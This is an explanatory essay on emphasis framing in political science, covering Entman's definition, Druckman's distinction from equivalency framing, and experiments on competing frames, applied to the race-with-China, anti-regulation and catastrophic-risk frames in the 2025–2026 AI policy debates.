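# Emphasis framing in political communication and in AI policy debates

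## What a frame is, and how emphasis differs from equivalency framing

Emphasis framing means stressing some considerations about an issue over others so that an audience gives them more weight. A consideration is any reason, value or fact that bears on a person's judgement of the issue. Most public issues involve many considerations, and anyone who discusses such an issue has to choose which ones to stress.

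A hypothetical bill would require AI companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. One senator presents it as a safety rule that would keep a model that could help someone build a weapon from reaching the public. Another presents it as a handicap in a race with China, because American companies would spend months on tests while their Chinese competitors kept working. The senators do not contradict each other, since a law can both reduce danger and slow companies down. They want listeners to judge the bill by different considerations. Calling either speech a frame does not settle whether the tests would catch anything or whether the delay would last months.

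### Entman's definition

Much of the research starts from *Framing*, a short article in which the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) complained that several disciplines used the word casually, with no shared meaning. Entman reduced framing to selection and salience. To frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that favours a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is in the wrong or what should be done.

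Entman uses "salience" to mean how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. Writers can raise it by putting the information in a prominent place, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. But salience also depends on readers' existing beliefs. Readers may notice a point mentioned once deep in an article if it fits those beliefs, and miss even a heavily stressed point if it doesn't. Finding a frame in a text therefore doesn't prove that it influenced anyone.

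A frame can serve four functions: defining a problem, diagnosing its causes, making moral judgments and recommending remedies. Entman illustrates them with the Cold War frame that long dominated American foreign news. Journalists who used it treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems and blamed communist rebels for them. They condemned the rebels' actions as atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. Few texts serve all four functions. One sentence may serve several, and many sentences serve none. The senator who talks about China defines a problem (lost ground) and implies a remedy (vote no), but may make no moral judgment.

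Selection also involves omission, and Entman thinks what is left out may matter as much as what is included. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders debated whether to go to war soon or try sanctions first, with war likely later. They tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists ordinarily didn't treat a view as news if no leader was pressing it, so someone could read about the debate in the papers every day and hardly see negotiation mentioned.

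Entman finds frames in four places. Communicators have frames in the form of beliefs that guide what they decide to say. The text contains frames in its keywords, stock phrases, images and choice of sources. Receivers have their own frames, which may not match those in the text, and the culture has a common stock of frames that everyone draws on. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, by the political scientist James Druckman (2001), lists seven conflicting definitions from the literature and supplies terms to distinguish these places. A frame in communication is the set of considerations that a speaker or text selects and stresses when presenting an issue. A frame in thought is the set of considerations that a person treats as most important when judging it. A framing effect is a difference in opinion caused by the frame that people received.

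### Equivalency and emphasis

Druckman's article is also the source of the distinction between equivalency framing and emphasis framing. Equivalency framing means describing logically identical information in different words. The standard example is the Asian disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, but about 72 per cent chose A. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain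 option.

Besides switching between gains and losses, a speaker can create an equivalency frame by changing the unit. In an experiment by the political scientist Rasmus Pedersen, survey respondents gave more support to an education initiative that cost $250 a month than to one that cost $3,000 a year.

In emphasis framing, speakers change the content of a message by stressing different considerations about the same issue. The usual example is a rally by a hate group. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan.

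A practical way to tell the two kinds of framing apart is to ask whether a listener can work out one description from the other. Anyone who knows that 600 lives are at stake and that 200 people will be saved can subtract to find that 400 will die. But a listener can't infer the risk of a street fight from the Klan's right to speak. Neither description of the AI bill can be worked out from the other either, so they are a case of emphasis framing.

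Some cases are harder to classify. American respondents have favoured more government help for "poor people" while opposing it for "people on welfare", and some scholars treat this as purely a wording effect. Druckman reasonably doubts this, because many poor people are not on welfare and the two questions may therefore concern different groups. The order of questions can also affect answers. In an old American survey, 36 per cent agreed that Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States, but the figure rose to 73 per cent when respondents were first asked whether American reporters should be free to work in Russia. Although the question about Communist reporters was worded identically in both cases, Druckman places the result closer to emphasis framing than to equivalency framing, because the earlier question introduces the consideration of treating both sides alike.

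Scholars called both kinds "framing" from early on. Entman's main example of selection and salience is the disease problem, which is equivalency framing. Entman then turns to public opinion on AIDS, an example of emphasis framing. A majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Entman does not distinguish between the two kinds of example, and scholars have since argued about whether one concept can cover both.

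### Weights and evaluations

Chong and Druckman, who went on to develop a theory of when frames work, describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ

Here *i* indexes the considerations a person brings to the issue, vᵢ is the person's evaluation of the proposal on consideration *i*, and wᵢ is the weight of that consideration.

Suppose a voter scores the testing law at +3 on safety and −2 on the race with China. With equal weights of 0.5, the voter's attitude is 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5, which is mild support. The voter then hears a month of speeches about China, and the weights move to 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for the race. The attitude becomes 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so the voter now opposes the law without having changed any belief about what it would do. With these scores, support turns to opposition when the weight on safety falls below 0.4.

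Persuasion by new information changes the scores rather than the weights. If the weights stay at 0.5 each but the voter reads a convincing report that the tests would catch nothing dangerous, the score on safety falls from +3 to 0 and the attitude is again −1.0. A pollster who asked only about support for the law would see the same drop in both cases and could not tell whether framing or persuasion had caused it. Druckman, following Nelson and Oxley, makes the same distinction with the example of a new housing project. Framing affects whether the economy or the environment matters more in judging the project, while persuasion affects whether people think its economic effect would be good or bad.

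Real messages seldom respect this division. It is hard to stress the race with China without saying something about it, for instance that Chinese companies are close behind or that the tests would take half a year. A listener who believes the speaker then gives the race more weight and also thinks worse of the law on that score. Suppose the score on the race falls from −2 to −4:

| What changes | Safety: score, weight | Race: score, weight | Attitude |
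|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3, 0.5 | −2, 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Weights only | +3, 0.2 | −2, 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Score on the race only | +3, 0.5 | −4, 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | +3, 0.2 | −4, 0.8 | −2.6 |

Changing the weights alone lowers support for the law by 1.5 points, and adding the new information alone lowers it by 1.0, but doing both lowers it by 3.1. The extra 0.6 arises because the model multiplies scores by weights, so it can't be attributed to either change alone. An experimenter who gives people a message that does both, and measures only their final attitude, cannot tell how much of the effect was due to framing.

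### Is emphasis framing a concept of its own?

Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, want to refocus the study of framing on equivalency, largely because of this difficulty. They blame much of the confusion on Entman's definition, which other scholars had by then cited nearly 1,500 times. They argue that if framing means making some aspect of an issue more salient, then almost any difference between two messages counts as a difference in framing, and the concept explains too much to be of much use.

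Cacciatore and colleagues base their argument on how the effects come about. In agenda-setting, heavy news coverage of an issue leads people to regard it as important. In priming, people use an issue that coverage has brought to mind as a standard for judging other things. Both depend on accessibility, which is how readily a consideration comes to mind at the moment of judgement. Cacciatore and colleagues hold that framing depends on applicability, which is how relevant and convincing a person finds a consideration, given the ideas they already have. They expect accessibility effects in nearly everyone who meets a message, but framing effects only in people whose existing ideas match it. Researchers who define framing by salience mix the two processes together, and so make framing look more widespread and powerful than it is.

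They also object that two emphasis frames contain different arguments, one of which may simply be better. In that case, an experiment has measured the quality of a message and reported it as framing. Equivalency frames avoid this problem because the information stays the same. The critics therefore propose dropping emphasis frames from framing research and looking for new kinds of equivalency frame, including visual ones. As a promising lead, they cite an experiment in which participants liked hypothetical candidates better when researchers had secretly blended the participant's own features into the candidate's photograph. At the very least, they ask scholars to specify the type of framing they mean instead of just writing "framing".

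That minimum request is hard to dispute. The larger proposal, to limit framing to equivalency, would exclude much of political argument, which consists mostly of choosing what to stress. Druckman gives examples: campaign finance as free speech or as corruption, gun control as the right to bear arms or as public safety, affirmative action as remedy or as reverse discrimination. None of these pairs restates a single fact in two ways. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports that about nine in ten of the frames researchers have tested in political experiments are emphasis frames, and gives realism as a main reason to keep studying them. Politicians and journalists do sometimes choose between 95 per cent employment and 5 per cent unemployment, but they spend far more of their time deciding whether to talk about jobs at all. Even Iyengar's study of television news about terrorism,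 which Cacciatore and colleagues call seminal, compared stories about isolated attacks with stories that supplied political background. Because those stories differed in content, the strict definition would exclude them.

The neighbouring concepts are also easier to separate than the complaint suggests. Druckman distinguishes them by what varies in the message and what changes in the audience. If months of headlines about AI lead people to name it among the country's main problems, that is agenda-setting. If the same headlines lead them to judge the president by the government's record on AI, that is priming. An emphasis framing effect occurs when they judge a particular AI bill by its bearing on China rather than on safety. The mechanism can also differ. Nelson and colleagues found that their Klan stories changed how important viewers thought public order was, not how readily the idea came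 to mind.

Emphasis framing is still hard to distinguish from persuasion. Critics are right that a great many experiments fail to separate the two, as the arithmetic in the testing law example shows, but the remedy is to measure weights and beliefs separately. Dropping the concept would leave the most common form of political argument without a name, and equivalency frames are not wholly free of the problem either.

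### Are framing effects irrational?

Equivalency effects are famous largely because they violate a norm of consistent choice. Tversky and Kahneman called this norm invariance, meaning that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. In the disease problem, different people answered the two versions, but if the groups were alike, at least half of all respondents (72 minus 22 per cent) would have chosen the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Nobody can say which programme such people prefer, so a government could not act on their wishes. As Druckman points out, it makes no sense to suppose that people have come to care more about avoiding 5 per cent unemployment than about securing 95 per cent employment.

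It is less clear how often this happens in politics. The original disease problem produces one of the strongest framing effects on record, and the effect tends to fade when people have to give a reason for their choice. Druckman repeated the problem with students and, in some versions, replaced the neutral labels with party names. With neutral labels, 68 per cent chose the certain option when the text described lives saved and 24 per cent when it described deaths, a gap of 44 points. Among students who identified with a party, the gap shrank to 15 points when their own party backed the certain option and to 11 when the opposing party did. Changing which party backed the certain option moved the answers by more than 40 points. Following a party may have its own dangers, but a party's endorsement at least gives people information that a switch from "saved" to "die" does not.

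Research on real problems suggests a different kind of limit. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman gave a representative sample of American adults facts about matters such as drinking water and access to hospitals. People who read how many Americans lacked safe water were more worried and angrier than people who read how many had it, and more inclined to want government attention. But support for policies was the same whether a measure was described as increasing good outcomes or reducing bad ones.

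On the information leakage account, people can have good reason to respond to equivalency frames, because speakers do not pick their words at random. Sports commentators talk about a team's wins when it is doing well and its losses when it is doing badly, so a listener who hears "they have lost four of ten" can sensibly infer that somebody expected better. "They have won six of ten" is logically equivalent but suggests a different view of the team. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) extend this argument to framing in general. Every message has to take some form, and they see framing effects as a sensible response to the different information that messages convey. But as Sahn and colleagues note, a reasonable inference can still be false, and the resulting preferences can still breach invariance.

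Emphasis effects do not need this defence, because they do not violate any such norm. Someone who supports the Klan's right to march, hears about the risk of violence and then decides that safety matters more has responded to a reason. So has the voter who turns against the testing law after hearing about the race with China, if that race really bears on the law. In the model, the weights have changed, and consistency does not require any particular weights.

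People can still change how they weigh considerations for bad reasons. If they judge by whatever they have heard most often or most recently, a politician with enough airtime can determine their opinions, and Druckman accepts that citizens would then have few defences. If they instead consider whether a point deserves the weight the speaker gives it, emphasis framing looks much more like ordinary argument. Whether an emphasis effect is reasonable therefore depends on the psychological process behind it, which we can't infer from the size of the change in opinion.

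Entman saw a further problem, which remains even if everyone reasons well. Suppose an issue can be framed in three ways, and public approval is 40, 50 or 60 per cent depending on which frame people hear. To decide which figure is the true one, the contending parties would first have to agree on which frame was the most accurate, fair and complete, and that is a large part of what they disagree about.

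## How emphasis frames change opinion, and what happens when frames compete

Someone who changes their mind after hearing a frame may have responded to repetition alone or to a reason they thought about. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) propose a theory of when each is likely and test it using competing frames.

### Availability, accessibility and applicability

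In this theory, a consideration has to go through three steps before it affects an opinion. It must first be available, meaning the person has it in memory and can connect it to the issue. Suppose a senator attacks the AI testing law with a passing remark about Beijing. The remark won't change the opinion of a listener who doesn't know that Chinese companies build advanced models.

The consideration must also be accessible, meaning it comes readily to mind, since people know far more than they can think about at once. A voter may have known about Chinese AI for years and still not think of it when a pollster asks about testing, unless the news covered a speech about it the night before. Recent or frequent exposure makes a consideration more accessible, often without the person noticing.

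The last step is applicability. The voter remembers the speech and decides whether the race with China bears on the law. If the tests take only two weeks, the voter may conclude that it doesn't, and the frame won't change their opinion.

Many people never reach this last step, because weighing a consideration takes effort. Chong and Druckman expect people to do it consciously when they are motivated to get the issue right or when they meet opposing frames, which prompt them to compare. Otherwise, people rely on whichever considerations are accessible.

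A strong frame stresses considerations that the audience has available and finds applicable, and a weak frame does not. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, illustrate the difference with the hate group's rally. Its opponents have a strong frame if they warn of a threat to public safety and a weak one if they complain that the rally will hold up traffic for an afternoon. Strength in this sense depends on the audience, so even a sound argument makes a weak frame if people can't see its relevance. A false claim can make a strong frame if people believe it, which means that a frame that persuades people in every experiment may still be misleading.

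### Three predictions about competition

Before these experiments, political scientists had two main expectations about what happens when frames compete. The first drew on John Zaller's argument in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind at the time. If so, the side whose messages reach people more often should win.

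Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in 2004 that most experiments had given each participant only one side of the argument, which seldom happens in a real dispute. They expected opposing frames to cancel out, leaving people to decide by their own values. Someone who had just heard about both free speech and public order would support the rally if they cared more about liberty and oppose it if they cared more about order.

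Chong and Druckman predicted that when frames compete, the strongest one would influence opinion the most. They expected that repeating a weak argument would do little to make it more persuasive, and that opposing frames would cancel out only if they were about equally strong.

The predictions differ most when the two sides are unequal. Suppose supporters of the rally make a weak argument twice and opponents make a strong one once. Zaller's account predicts that support would grow, because the supporters' argument was repeated more often. Sniderman and Theriault would expect little net movement, and Chong and Druckman would expect opposition to grow.

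### The 2007 experiments

Chong and Druckman ran two experiments, one on a proposal to limit urban growth (869 participants) and one on an extremist group's request to hold a rally (1,277 participants). The participants were a mixture of adults and college students, and each experiment had 17 conditions. In pretests, people rated possible arguments, and Chong and Druckman used the ratings to sort the frames into strong and weak. Participants in the main experiments then read no framed editorial, one, or a combination that varied in side, strength and number of repetitions. The table gives the main results, with support on a scale from 0 to 1.

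| Issue | What participants read | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Urban growth | No frame | 0.57 |
| Urban growth | One editorial on saving open space (strong, for) | 0.70 |
| Urban growth | Two editorials on saving open space | 0.77 |
| Urban growth | Editorial on economic costs (strong, against) | 0.40 |
| Urban growth | Open space, with a weak frame against | 0.80 |
| Rally | No frame | 0.41 |
| Rally | Free speech (strong, for) | 0.60 |
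| Rally | Public safety (strong, against) | 0.26 |
| Rally | Weak frame for | 0.50 |
| Rally | Weak frame for, with a strong frame against | 0.26 |

A single editorial moved opinion a long way. A majority supported the proposal to limit growth after reading the open-space editorial, but not after reading the one on costs. A second open-space editorial raised support by a further 0.07, compared with 0.13 for the first.

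On its own, the weak frame in the rally experiment raised support by 0.09, about half as much as the free speech frame did. When it was paired with the strong public safety frame, it had no effect, and support fell to 0.26, the same level as with the public safety frame alone. This fits the idea that competition makes people judge whether a frame is applicable, since readers who saw only the weak argument had little reason to question it and no opposing argument to compare it with.

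In the urban growth experiment, the weak frame argued that the question was too complicated for ordinary voters to decide. Readers who saw it alongside the open-space argument supported the limits more (0.80) than readers who saw the open-space argument alone. Chong and Druckman call this a contrast effect, in which a poor argument against a proposal makes the case for it look better. If the effect is real, a campaign with only a weak argument might do better to say nothing. But each of the 17 conditions had only about 50 people, and 0.80 is barely above the 0.77 that two open-space editorials produced without opposition, so it is safer to conclude that the weak frame did not reduce the strong one's effect.

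Repeating a weak frame did not let it overcome a strong one, which counts heavily against the idea that the loudest side wins. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out when people read them together. This supports Sniderman and Theriault, but only in that special case, and a speaker with the stronger frame can still move opinion in open debate.

In this theory, political knowledge can strengthen or weaken framing effects. Informed people have more considerations for a frame to connect with, but they are also more likely to have firm opinions already. A study that doesn't separate these two tendencies could find either effect. Chong and Druckman also expect repetition to work best on people who know little about politics, since well-informed people are more inclined to compare the quality of the arguments.

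The claim that strong frames persuade risks being circular if a strong frame is defined as one that people find persuasive. The experiments partly avoid this problem because one group rated the frames and another took part in the experiments, and because a pretest rating doesn't imply that a weak frame will work alone and then fail completely in competition. But pretests only identify strong frames without explaining what makes them strong, so nobody can use the theory to predict which argument will win in a new debate without first asking an audience.

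How often a frame appears in newspapers does not show how strong it is. For their experiment on health care, Druckman and colleagues identified frames about government health insurance in 387 *New York Times* articles and asked 54 people to rate their effectiveness from 1 to 7. Opponents' argument that universal coverage would cost taxpayers too much scored 6.07, not significantly different from the 5.82 for supporters' argument that it would reduce inequality. An appeal to the free market scored only 3.41. Yet frames about cost appeared in 73 per cent of the articles and the inequality frame in just 6 per cent.

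### Frames that arrive at different times

In the 2007 experiments, people read the competing frames in one sitting. A real debate lasts for months, and one side often gets its message out well before the other replies. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, reproduced this delay in two experiments, one on urban sprawl and the other on the Patriot Act, the surveillance law the United States passed after the September 11 attacks. Participants read a frame supporting one side and later, typically, a frame supporting the other.

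Most participants followed whichever frame they had read last. People who read about open space first and housing costs later opposed limits on growth, while those who read the frames in the reverse order supported the limits. The effect of the earlier frame had decayed by then, so it did little to offset the later one. Two messages that cancel out when people hear them together can therefore produce a one-sided opinion when people hear them weeks apart.

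This recency effect was weaker for the Patriot Act, and it also depended on how people processed the information. The later frame had little effect on people who had formed a strong opinion when they read the first one.

In *Counter-Framing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman varied when and how often people met a counterframe (a frame that answers an earlier one). They found that the best strategy for countering a frame depends on the audience. People who were motivated to form a strong opinion from the initial frame tended to defend that opinion against counterframes, so a slow reply is risky with them. Opponents have more time to reply when the audience is less engaged, because the initial message is fading anyway.

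### When people choose what to read

All these experiments used captive audiences, who read what the researchers gave them and, as far as could be arranged, nothing else on the subject in between. Druckman and colleagues relaxed this condition in a health care experiment they ran between November 2010 and February 2011, several months after President Obama signed his health care reform.

The 547 participants, students and other adults around Northwestern University, took part in four weekly sessions. In the first, some read two articles that used the inequality frame to support universal government insurance, and others read two that used the costs frame to oppose it. In the second and third sessions, some participants read only about unrelated subjects such as college football and 3-D films, while others read four more articles each week that repeated their original frame. In the fourth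 session, participants read two articles that used the opposite frame from the one they had started with.

Participants in another group could choose what to read, if anything, during 15 minutes each week on a website of 35 articles. The titles made each article's topic and frame clear. Four articles used the participant's original frame, four used the opposing frame, and six framed health care in other ways. The rest covered other political issues or nonpolitical topics.

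The table shows average support for government insurance in the first and last sessions, on a seven-point scale. Among people who read no health care frames, support stayed at about 4.9 throughout.

| Between the first and last sessions | Inequality first, costs last | Costs first, inequality last |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles only | 5.43, then 4.47 | 3.75, then 5.35 |
| First frame repeated | 5.63, then 5.40 | 3.50, then 3.82 |
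| Free choice of articles | 5.56, then 5.19 | 3.74, then 3.95 |

When people read only unrelated articles in between, they switched sides, as in the 2010 study. The group that had been most hostile to government insurance became the most favourable. Repeating the original frame almost eliminated the switch. Letting people choose which articles to read did too, which is more surprising because the website offered equal numbers of articles for each frame.

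Druckman and colleagues attribute this to biased searching. They expected people to pick articles that agreed with the opinion they had just formed, to rate opposing arguments as less effective, and to become more certain as a result. This is plausible given a meta-analysis they cite, in which people were more selective about political information than about any other topic. The averages don't prove it, since reading several articles on any side of an issue might also make people surer of what they already think. Under either explanation, once people have even a little interest in looking for information themselves, the advantage shifts from the side that speaks last to the side that speaks first.

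The sample limits what we can conclude from this. Of the non-student adults, 68 per cent were Democrats, and each of the eleven conditions again had only about 50 people. Participants were also given a page of articles in a laboratory, where political news is harder to ignore than at home.

Unlike most framing experimenters, Druckman and colleagues asked participants how important equality and costs were to them in thinking about health care. The answers shifted in line with the frames. This is some evidence that the frames changed how much weight people gave these considerations, and did not simply persuade them about what the reform would do.

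### Exposure before the experiment

Participants may also have encountered a frame before the experiment begins, which researchers call pretreatment. The voter in the testing law example gave the race with China a weight of 0.8 after a month of speeches. If this voter then joins an experiment and reads an article about China, the article may have no effect. If most participants are like this voter, the researcher will find no difference between those who read the article and those who didn't, and may conclude that the frame is weak even though it had already influenced both groups.

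To avoid the problem, researchers have often picked issues that the news rarely covers, such as the regulation of hog farms. Druckman and colleagues chose a famous issue but a quiet period, when *The New York Times* was printing about five articles a week on health care reform in its main section, down from 16 a year earlier. Choosing obscure issues makes it easier to identify what caused a change in opinion. But researchers then mostly study opinions that are easy to change and quick to fade, so their results probably overstate the effect of one more message in a debate that people have followed for years. A null result on a much-discussed issue is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the frame has no effect or that it had already changed people's opinions before the study.

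### How large are the effects?

A single experiment with 50 people per condition gives only a rough estimate of the size of a framing effect. In *Real, but Limited*, Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner (2022) pooled 138 experiments on political framing with a total of 64,083 participants. They report effect sizes as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. This lets them combine studies that used different scales. On a seven-point question with a standard deviation of 1.5, a *d* of 0.41 is a difference of about 0.6 points.

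The average effect on attitudes was 0.41. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts about 66 per cent of the people who received a frame above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the frame had no effect. The effect on emotions was slightly larger, at 0.47, but the effect on behaviour was only 0.11, which would put about 54 per cent above the average. A frame may therefore change how people feel about a policy without having much influence on their behaviour.

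Competition reduced the average effect on attitudes to 0.18, less than half the overall figure. As in the 2007 experiments, opposing frames weakened each other without always cancelling out. But a campaigner can't predict the result of a particular contest from the average alone, because it can include contests between two equally strong frames, where opinion hardly moves, and contests like the one over the rally, where a weak argument left a strong one with its full effect.

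## The main frames in AI policy debates

Three frames recur in the AI policy debates of 2025 and 2026: the race with China, innovation against regulation, and catastrophic risk. Examples of each are easy to find, but measuring how common they are requires a repeatable method.

### How researchers identify frames

Researchers usually measure frames through content analysis, in which people or software systematically code texts to record which frames appear and how often. They choose an issue and list candidate frames, drawn from theory or from a sample of the texts. They then write rules for deciding when a text contains each frame, and check that separate coders agree before counting the frames.

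In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied how speeches in 33 national parliaments framed AI and work between January 2023 and April 2026. They used word lists in many languages to select 19,411 of about 1.5 million speeches, of which 5,317 proved relevant. The coding rules separated diagnosis (AI as a threat to workers or as an opportunity) from response (regulate, invest, retrain or compensate). People refined the rules on difficult cases, and a Google language model then coded the speeches without information on the speaker's party.

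To check the model, the lead human coder judged 538 speeches. Person and model agreed 97.8 per cent of the time on whether a speech was relevant. Since two coders who guessed would also agree fairly often, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.947, which implies that guessing alone would have produced agreement on about 58 per cent of the speeches. On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, kappa fell to 0.679.

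Researchers can also start without a list of frames. A topic model, which is software that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, can sort millions of articles and turn up subjects that nobody thought to look for. But articles on the same subject can frame it differently. A model might group every article that mentions China, chips and export controls, although one urges Congress to drop safety rules and another argues that the AI race itself is the danger. To get from topics to frames, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, read the newspaper articles and social media posts most typical of each topic and interviewed 57 AI professionals. One debate they identified was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, and people on both sides of it can use much the same vocabulary.

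### The three frames side by side

The table gives a typical version of each frame, using Entman's four functions. Individual speakers often leave some of them out.

| Function | Race with China | Innovation against regulation | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | America may lose its lead in AI | Useful technology may come late or never | People may lose control of very capable AI |
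| Cause | A determined rival, and rules that slow American companies | Overcautious officials and conflicting state laws | Developers who build faster than anyone learns to control the results |
| Moral judgement | Democracies should lead, not authoritarian governments | Officials should not obstruct people who build things | Nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives |
| Remedy | Usually fewer rules and more investment | Repeal rules, or override state laws | Pause or ban development until it is safe |

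### The race with China

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, with an order declaring America "in a race for global technology dominance" (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz had said that May, when announcing a hearing, that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. Gilad Abiri (2025) collects many such statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google and Anthropic also wrote of competition and American leadership. Chinese leaders talk in similar terms. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies.

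The best case for the frame starts with the military uses of AI. If a hostile government could turn a lead in AI into better weapons, surveillance or cyberattacks, then falling behind is dangerous, and one country's restraint does not remove the danger if its rival carries on. The leading country may also be able to set the rules later.

People who use the frame tend to say little about harms at home or dangers both countries share, such as an accident or a terrorist using a stolen model. They also seldom mention that China regulates its own companies. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a proposed licensing scheme but kept security assessments and a duty to file algorithms with the government.

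Abiri accepts that national security matters but argues that deregulation fails to protect it. The case for deregulating assumes that a lead in AI will last, that rules slow companies down, and that speed makes a country safer. Abiri disputes that a lead will last, citing figures from early 2025 showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri also disputes that speed brings safety, arguing that removing safeguards helps propagandists now, will later help people who want biological weapons, and eventually leads to AI that nobody controls. Deregulation in each country also gives the other a reason to deregulate.

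The figures on the gap weaken the race frame less than they seem to. Someone who fears China could take a shrinking lead as a reason to hurry, and even a lead of a few months might matter if AI began to speed up its own development. Abiri's point about safeguards is stronger, because a stolen model that helps people make weapons is dangerous regardless of who built it. But it supports only rules that reduce such dangers, not rules that just add paperwork.

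### Innovation against regulation

In June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". An order of December 2025 had made the same complaint about state laws. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, says that order presents "excessive state regulation" as an obstacle to winning the AI race. OpenAI has complained of a "patchwork" of state rules, and Google has asked for federal law to override them.

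Speakers often combine this frame with the race frame, but it does not require a rival. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. That argument would apply even if China had no AI companies.

The strongest argument against regulating AI is that regulation can do harm that is hard to see. If a rule delays a medical tool, for example, nobody can name the patients the tool would have saved. Small companies also struggle most with compliance, and a rule written for this year's models may not suit next year's.

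The frame directs attention away from the people harmed when a product goes wrong, and from which innovations are worth having. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) recalls the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. It eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and many people dismissed its critics as opponents of progress. Leach also examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. In Leach's reading, participants used stories about progress to make some kinds of regulation seem sensible and others unworkable or even anti-American. The analysis is evidence of how people argued, but not of whether they persuaded any senators.

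Critics mainly reply that this is a false choice. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up investment, because companies hesitate when they don't know what they may be liable for. Much of the research behind this reply concerns environmental law, where a 2017 review found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This research gives reason to doubt that rules always hold industry back, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where companies replace their models within months and a short delay may do more harm.

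### Catastrophic risk

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and asked Congress to ban superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

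In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) gives a strong argument for taking such warnings seriously. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that the acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher than that. One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, provided someone imagined a large enough disaster. Price answers that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The argument therefore depends on how far we should trust those estimates, and Price acknowledges major figures on both sides.

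Campaigners who use this frame say less about the benefits that a ban would delay, or about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Some critics also say that extinction warnings serve AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price quotes, said that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The charge is somewhat plausible, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence warning about extinction that year. But the warnings could benefit these companies and still be true. The charge also fits the 2025 statement poorly, because its signatories want to prohibit something that leading companies are trying to build. Researchers can test separately, by experiment, whether the warnings distract people from present harms.

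Another reply uses the race frame. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that if America stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, respond in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, winning safely is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe.

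The logic is easiest to see in a simplified version with equally capable states, where losing is worth 0 and a state that races against a paused rival always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause gets:

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 2.3. Governments that consider catastrophe at least that bad have no reason to break a joint pause. They would still race if they expected the other side to, since the risk of catastrophe would be the same either way and they might win. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the governments trust each other to pause.

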